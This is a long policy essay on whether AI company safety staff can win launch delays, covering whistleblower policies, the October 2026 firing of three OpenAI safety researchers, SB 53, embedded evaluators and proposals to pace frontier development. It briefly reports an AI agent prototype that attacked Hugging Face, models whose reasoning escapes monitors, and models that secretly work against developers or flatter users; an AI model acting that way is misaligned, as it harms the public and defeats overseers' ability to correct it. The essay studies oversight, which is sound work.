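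Companies do not publish how many safety staff they employ or how many leave. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025, from public career profiles, that the share of recruits still at the company after two years was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These estimates cover all staff, so they don't show whether safety researchers leave more often than other employees. A company can lose a third of its recruits within two years without any of them leaving in protest.

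Safety staff join these companies as well as leave them. VKTR reports that in the same month Sharma left Anthropic, his colleague Dylan Scandinaro, who also worked on safety, went to OpenAI to become its head of preparedness. Scandinaro was also worried, writing that the risks included "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and he responded by joining the company that Leike had left in protest. VKTR names two more people who left Anthropic early in 2026 to "start something new".

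Later reports can attribute an individual employee's views to the company. Financial Express wrote in October that Anthropic had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but that was Hubinger's personal estimate. Newport also named the company in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Working at a frontier company doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster. Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

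How widely a warning spreads is no better as a measure. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way. Coxon's audience was also more willing to listen than Leike's had been, because many Americans had turned against AI data centres in the meantime. In one Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly.

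Surveys give a better picture of researchers' views than resignations do because they also include people who have not resigned. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and most did not work at frontier companies. A company could find out what its safety staff think of a planned launch by surveying all of them anonymously before it decides.

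## What protects employees who object?

Suppose a safety researcher recommends a two-month delay and the chief executive decides to launch anyway. If she doesn't want to resign, she can ask senior colleagues to reconsider, use the company's complaints hotline, try to reach a director, report the company to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Using the hotline is less risky for her than talking to a journalist, but hotline complaints usually go to people who work for the chief executive. Of the people she might approach, only the executives and directors can stop the launch.

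### Complaining inside the company

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, and in January 2026 it expanded the policy from 3 pages to 13. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who raise concerns, called the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

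OpenAI's policy (2026) separates safety concerns from misconduct such as fraud or harassment. A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that the company's technology might harm customers, other people or society, so the policy covers much that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. Staff can raise a concern in ordinary discussions, take it to the Compliance team or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, and it counts isolating someone as retaliation, along with firing or demoting them.

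Compliance then reviews the concern with experts in the subject. It can pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI describes the goal as checking whether the right decision-makers had sufficient information, and says the process is not a formal investigation. This would help our researcher if a manager had kept her test results from the chief executive, but much less if the chief executive had read them and disagreed. OpenAI asks employees in that position to consider whether the decision involved good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

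The process may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30. It sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, and GPT-4o's testers had only a week. AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome or take the concern directly to the board committee. It also doubts that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate, since most people at US technology companies work "at will", so their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

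Anthropic's published procedure is narrower. The current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report suspected violations of that policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to protect the employee from retaliation, investigate promptly and give the board quarterly updates on all such reports. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

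But an employee can use this procedure only to report a broken rule. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer follow every step and approve a model she considers dangerous, she has no violation to report. Now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, fewer launches can break the policy. When AIWI reviewed the procedure, Anthropic had not published its separate policies for other kinds of misconduct.

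Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

AIWI recommends getting independent legal advice before reporting anything serious. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 90% of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about 90% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

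### How equity can buy silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticize the company) or risk losing their vested equity (the part of their stake they had already earned). The agreement had no end date, and Vox reported that it also barred people from revealing that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing equity worth nearly $2 million when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Within about a week of Vox's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise.

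Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, though he may have signed them without reading every provision. The threat of losing equity could keep former employees who had signed a non-disparagement agreement quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Outsiders also could not tell whether someone who left OpenAI without complaint before May 2024 was content or had signed such an agreement.

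Anthropic has since promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with such a clause, the employee may disclose that the clause exists.

These changes protect what employees have already earned, but those who are fired can still lose their unvested shares. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company fires her after one year, she loses $1.5 million. If she thinks objecting to a launch raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, objecting has an expected cost of $150,000, even though nothing in her contract forbids it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly argues that at-will employment and the prospect of losing future payouts may deter OpenAI's staff from coming forward.

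### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Those who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The group argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

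| Request | What OpenAI and Anthropic have done |
|---|---|
| Do not ban criticism about risks, or take away vested pay because of it | OpenAI dropped its exit clause, and Anthropic limits such clauses |
| Let current and former staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Both have anonymous channels, but reports normally go to company staff |
| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets | OpenAI says it encourages debate, and Anthropic staff have criticized the industry publicly |
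| Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Neither has publicly promised this |

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because any employee could decide that the other routes had failed and publish information that might help a rival or an attacker. The signatories tried to address this by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one existed. They wanted that process to include an independent body, so that employees could raise concerns outside the company without going to the press.

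OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The company says this is necessary because of the technology's implications for US national security. Every company needs such a rule, but staff may not know which safety concerns they can raise without revealing a trade secret. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute about how they had handled sensitive information.

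### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

All three had raised concerns inside the company about designs that could make models harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable, but staff would miss some of those signs. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not see.

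On 1 September, a news article claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by Hindustan Times. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings about a week later.

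OpenAI first said that the three fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined" in a letter the three had published the day before. The leaders denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." Financial Express published their statement in full.

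The researchers deny the allegations and say they never received a written explanation. They defended themselves in posts, interviews and the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason for the firings |
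| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details | No public details about his case |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

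They also denied being the source for the article about Astra. They said it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, told the Journal that he had not leaked anything either. The three mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning about the loss of monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the firings "pretextual" in a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He later sounded less certain, saying part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

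### What the three asked for

They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. It made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, and should not use the firings as a reason to limit their access.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models. While companies depend on this for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
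3. It should publicly support open discussion with outside safety researchers, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers, so it had not cut them off, though the three had feared it would. The 9 October statement did not include the clear rules the three had asked for. Setting such rules would probably be the easiest recommendation to carry out, since OpenAI could list the approved apps, the information staff may share and a person to ask when unsure.

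### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not said publicly what sensitive information it believes the three mishandled or who received it. It may be right to withhold this, since the details could reveal the secret it was trying to protect or expose private employment records. It has said that Signal was not the only reason and that Wang's access to the inbox was not the problem, but outsiders still don't know the main reason. None of the accounts reports a finding by a court, a regulator or the board committee.

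Before the event, OpenAI had already listed unapproved communication channels and unauthorized disclosure to third parties as examples of misconduct in its January policy. However, METR was an unusual third party, because OpenAI had asked it to investigate and had told Korbak to work with it. Using an unapproved app for an approved conversation is a much less serious breach than giving away a model's design.

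It would help to know what happened to the other employees whom security staff questioned. The researchers' explanation would look stronger if OpenAI kept people who had used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned about monitoring, and OpenAI's would look stronger if it fired or disciplined them too. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company that finds an employee troublesome may look harder for a breach and punish it more harshly.

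The firings may discourage other staff, whatever the real reason was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said he had earlier upset managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In both cases, the company and the researchers disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and outsiders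 could not inspect the material.

None of the four reportedly lost their job for recommending that OpenAI delay a particular model. In a closer case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

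### What the law covers

California's SB 53 gives some staff a right to object that doesn't depend on company policy. It applies to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a preparedness team would probably qualify, but an engineer who noticed the same danger while building a product might not.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow its published safety framework, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon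 or a model escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, though his warnings to OpenAI's managers might. If he sued and showed that protected warnings had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

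The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process and to give monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI noted that OpenAI had not written the monthly updates into its policy, although the company may still provide them. AIWI praised OpenAI for apparently letting all employees use the anonymous channel for these concerns.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can go to the authorities without telling the company first. The directive protects those who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. It is uncertain how far it would protect a researcher in San Francisco whose employer also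 sells its models in Europe.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but Congress had not passed it by 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety.

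The Great American AI Act, a separate draft in the House of Representatives, also includes whistleblower protections. The draft would override for three years state regulations aimed at AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Depending on the final wording, it could replace some of the protection that California staff already have.

### Is it protected to disagree with a lawful release?

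Disagreement alone is generally not a protected disclosure under these laws. But SB 53 also covers catastrophic dangers, so an employee can be protected even if the launch is legal. The table shows how the current rules would probably apply to a safety team member who raises an objection with her manager. No court appears to have ruled on these points under SB 53 yet.

| Her objection | California's SB 53 | EU protection for AI Act reports | OpenAI's own policy |
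|---|---|---|---|
| The launch breaks the company's safety framework | Yes, if her belief is reasonable | Only if it also breaches the AI Act | Yes |
| The launch follows the framework but could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company has failed in its duty to reduce the risk | Yes |
| One week of testing is too short to understand the model | Probably not | Only if the short testing breaches the AI Act | Yes |
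| The model flatters lonely users | Probably not | Only if it breaches the AI Act | Yes |

OpenAI's policy promises the broadest protection, but that promise may be the hardest to enforce. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an employee who agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework could have had protection under SB 53 even if that reading was wrong, because the law requires only a reasonable belief. A tester who thought GPT-4o needed another two weeks would have had a much weaker claim, even if more managers agreed with her.

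A researcher who writes to her manager that a model poses a specific danger of mass casualties is more likely to have legal protection than one who writes that she doesn't yet understand the model, though the second statement may be more accurate, particularly early in testing. This gives safety staff a reason to describe their concerns in the law's terms. Congress or California could remove the pressure to exaggerate by also protecting staff who report in good faith that a company hasn't tested a model enough to know whether it poses a catastrophic danger.

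## What can outside assessors, laws and agreements between companies change?

A safety researcher who recommends a delay can usually only try to persuade people at her own company, however well protected she is. Outsiders could make those people more likely to agree. An assessor could tell the public that the company had launched against advice, a regulator could punish or forbid the launch, and rivals could agree to wait too, so that waiting would put the company at less of a disadvantage.

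### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

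The comparison with bank supervisors overstates the power of embedded assessors, who can only report. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to stop what it is doing.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

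METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

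On 16 November, OpenAI announced a narrower programme, a pilot with four organisations. Much of the detail comes from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
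| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Some findings, though it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Partly trained versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents and some researchers | Findings, except those about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

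Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI decides which employees they may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information or demand redactions merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

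The interview rules matter most to staff who want a delay. Suppose an engineer outside the approved group tells Apollo that her team asked for another month of testing and an executive refused. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing this with her in any depth. It couldn't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. An engineer who fears for her job probably wouldn't contact Apollo.

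None of the terms that either company has announced gives an assessor the power to delay a release or a training run.

Critics say OpenAI's pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes" and said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz welcomed the work and approved of the assessors, but he pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI agreed only to a study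 of one training run and, provisionally, a later study of its monitoring.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it has a process for giving assessors statements about things they learn informally. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for the work. But Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, without any standards to follow.

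Neither company's assessors are entirely independent, because the companies choose them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least that much in building evaluation capacity. Either way, Accenture has a lot to lose by upsetting Anthropic.

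METR's role at Anthropic could make executives there more likely to accept a delay. If they know that METR can see a recommendation to delay and tell the public that they rejected it, they will want a better reason to do so. The effect depends on how quickly METR publishes, because a report that comes out three months after a launch can only influence the next one. An assessor can also weaken the case for waiting, because an executive could use a report that found no problems in one training run to dismiss a colleague's doubts about something the assessor never examined.

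As part of OpenAI's programme, OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would use it to learn how test results inform release decisions.

### What the law requires before a launch

US state laws mostly require companies to describe how they decide, and leave the decision to them. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. But the law sets no level of risk at which the company has to wait. If the framework says that the chief executive decides after reading the staff's advice, the chief executive can read a recommendation to wait two months, release the model the next day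 and still comply with the law.

| Law | What it requires around a release | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and a report on the model by the time of release | No, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework and report | No, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
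| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit of the developer's safety practices | No clear power to do so |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Risk assessment and mitigation. Companies that sign the Code also send the European Commission a report on the model | Yes, within the EU |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a safety team could have told executives that a launch was illegal, not just unwise. The state dropped the ban when it amended the act to resemble California's law.

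An audit helps a safety team if it checks whether the company kept the commitments in its framework. If the framework requires the company to consider staff advice, the auditor can look for evidence that it did. The auditor can't say that the company should have followed the advice unless the framework also required that.

The European Commission has the strongest power of these authorities. Since August 2026, it has been able to ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The law uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, and must explain in their report why they think the risk is acceptable. They don't have to wait for the Commission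 to approve the report, so the Commission would have to act quickly to stop a launch. Even then, the company could release the model outside the EU. The European rules apply to models that companies put on the market, so a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face would probably fall outside them.

A US court could also impose limits. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He asked a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and calls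 the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta is suing OpenAI over how it tests models, but he has yet to prove his allegations. Lawsuits like this can affect launches even if the company wins, because the state's lawyers can demand internal documents. An executive who rejects a written recommendation to delay has to consider how that would look in court. This gives the executive a reason to take the advice seriously, but also to ask safety staff not to put it in writing.

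### A power to block models

Federal legislation has mostly stalled. It may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

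1. Companies would assess risks before they train or use advanced models internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to employees'.
4. Companies would wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, possibly for 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

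The waiting period would help safety staff most directly. They now have to persuade an executive to wait, but under this rule the company would wait by default, and they could use the time to test the model. The rule would also apply to rivals, at least those in the United States. But it covers only the use of a model to build other models, so a company could presumably still sell the model to customers in the meantime.

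Anthropic plans to try a shorter, 14-day version of the rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of the essay. The company has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is twice as long as OpenAI's staff had to test GPT-4o, but it may still be too short to investigate an odd result.

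Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying, "Anthropic has to be judged on the basis of its actions." That is a fair test, and Anthropic's lobbying next year will show whether Bullock is right, because Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities.

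Other critics think the plan is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

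### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises to laws. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to maintain internal safety controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator examine them, and assign a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

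The accord has had some effect. OpenAI linked its November pilot to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz was suspicious because OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger promise. A vague commitment can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one it had already offered.

The board committee would change little at OpenAI, which already has one with authority to delay a release. It would change more at xAI or Meta, where safety staff have had no obvious group of directors to approach. But a committee at either company is unlikely to insist on a delay that the controlling shareholder opposes.

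### Could the companies agree to wait?

A company would find it easier to accept a delay if its rivals were waiting too. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, but didn't ask any company to delay a model.

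Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in his September essay. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was already speeding up the development of better AI and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

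He also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when others first proposed a pause. He argued that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or control, so extra time would have been of little use, but that researchers can now study the actual problem. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His argument also applies to delaying a single launch, which is more useful if the safety team knows what it would test.

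Rival executives quickly agreed with him in general terms. Altman said that he supported pacing and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed from the public. That approach would not help safety staff prevent risky training or internal use. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. None of these statements committed a company to a date or a model.

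Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". He has argued that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up. But his government agreed to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

### The case against slowing down

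Amodei makes one of the best arguments against delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, slowing it will mean more people die of diseases that could have been cured. This is a strong objection to a general slowdown of several years, but a much weaker one to holding back one model for six weeks while researchers keep using the previous one.

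The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel. Large companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators, but a startup may not be able to, so rules meant to slow the leaders could protect them from competition. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, although that would not satisfy a startup trying to build one.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially when the person proposing the rules runs a company that is winning. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarizes similar complaints about the employees' letter, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. That complaint is a little unfair to any single company, which would lose ground if it stopped alone,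 but it is a good one to raise with all the companies together.

Some researchers think it is too early to decide whether to slow AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion by researchers from the Institute for Progress, accepts that AI research may soon be largely automated, but leaves open how much this would speed up progress and how dangerous it would be. It recommends preparing now so that governments can slow development if it becomes necessary. It also warns that a political backlash could produce badly designed policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

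### Why a joint delay may be illegal

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models until March, a court might treat them as a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. The delay would leave customers with fewer models to choose from and give each company less reason to cut its prices. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and in serious cases the government can prosecute executives.

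Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree with each other to delay models. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. An AI company that said its rivals' launches would force it to cut corners would be making a similar argument.

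Companies have options that carry less legal risk than agreeing on launch dates. Each can independently decide to delay. They can share safety research or develop common testing standards, which courts usually judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law largely exempts lobbying. If they wanted to coordinate launch dates, they could first ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan, or ask Congress for an exemption.

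Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". For now, an executive who receives a recommendation to delay can't safely call a rival and suggest that they both wait, because doing so could violate antitrust law. The law can also serve as an excuse, since it doesn't stop any company from waiting alone.

### How could rivals check that everyone was waiting?

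Even a legal agreement would fail if each company suspected the others of cheating. A company that was behind could overtake the leader by secretly training a model, and that threat drives the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

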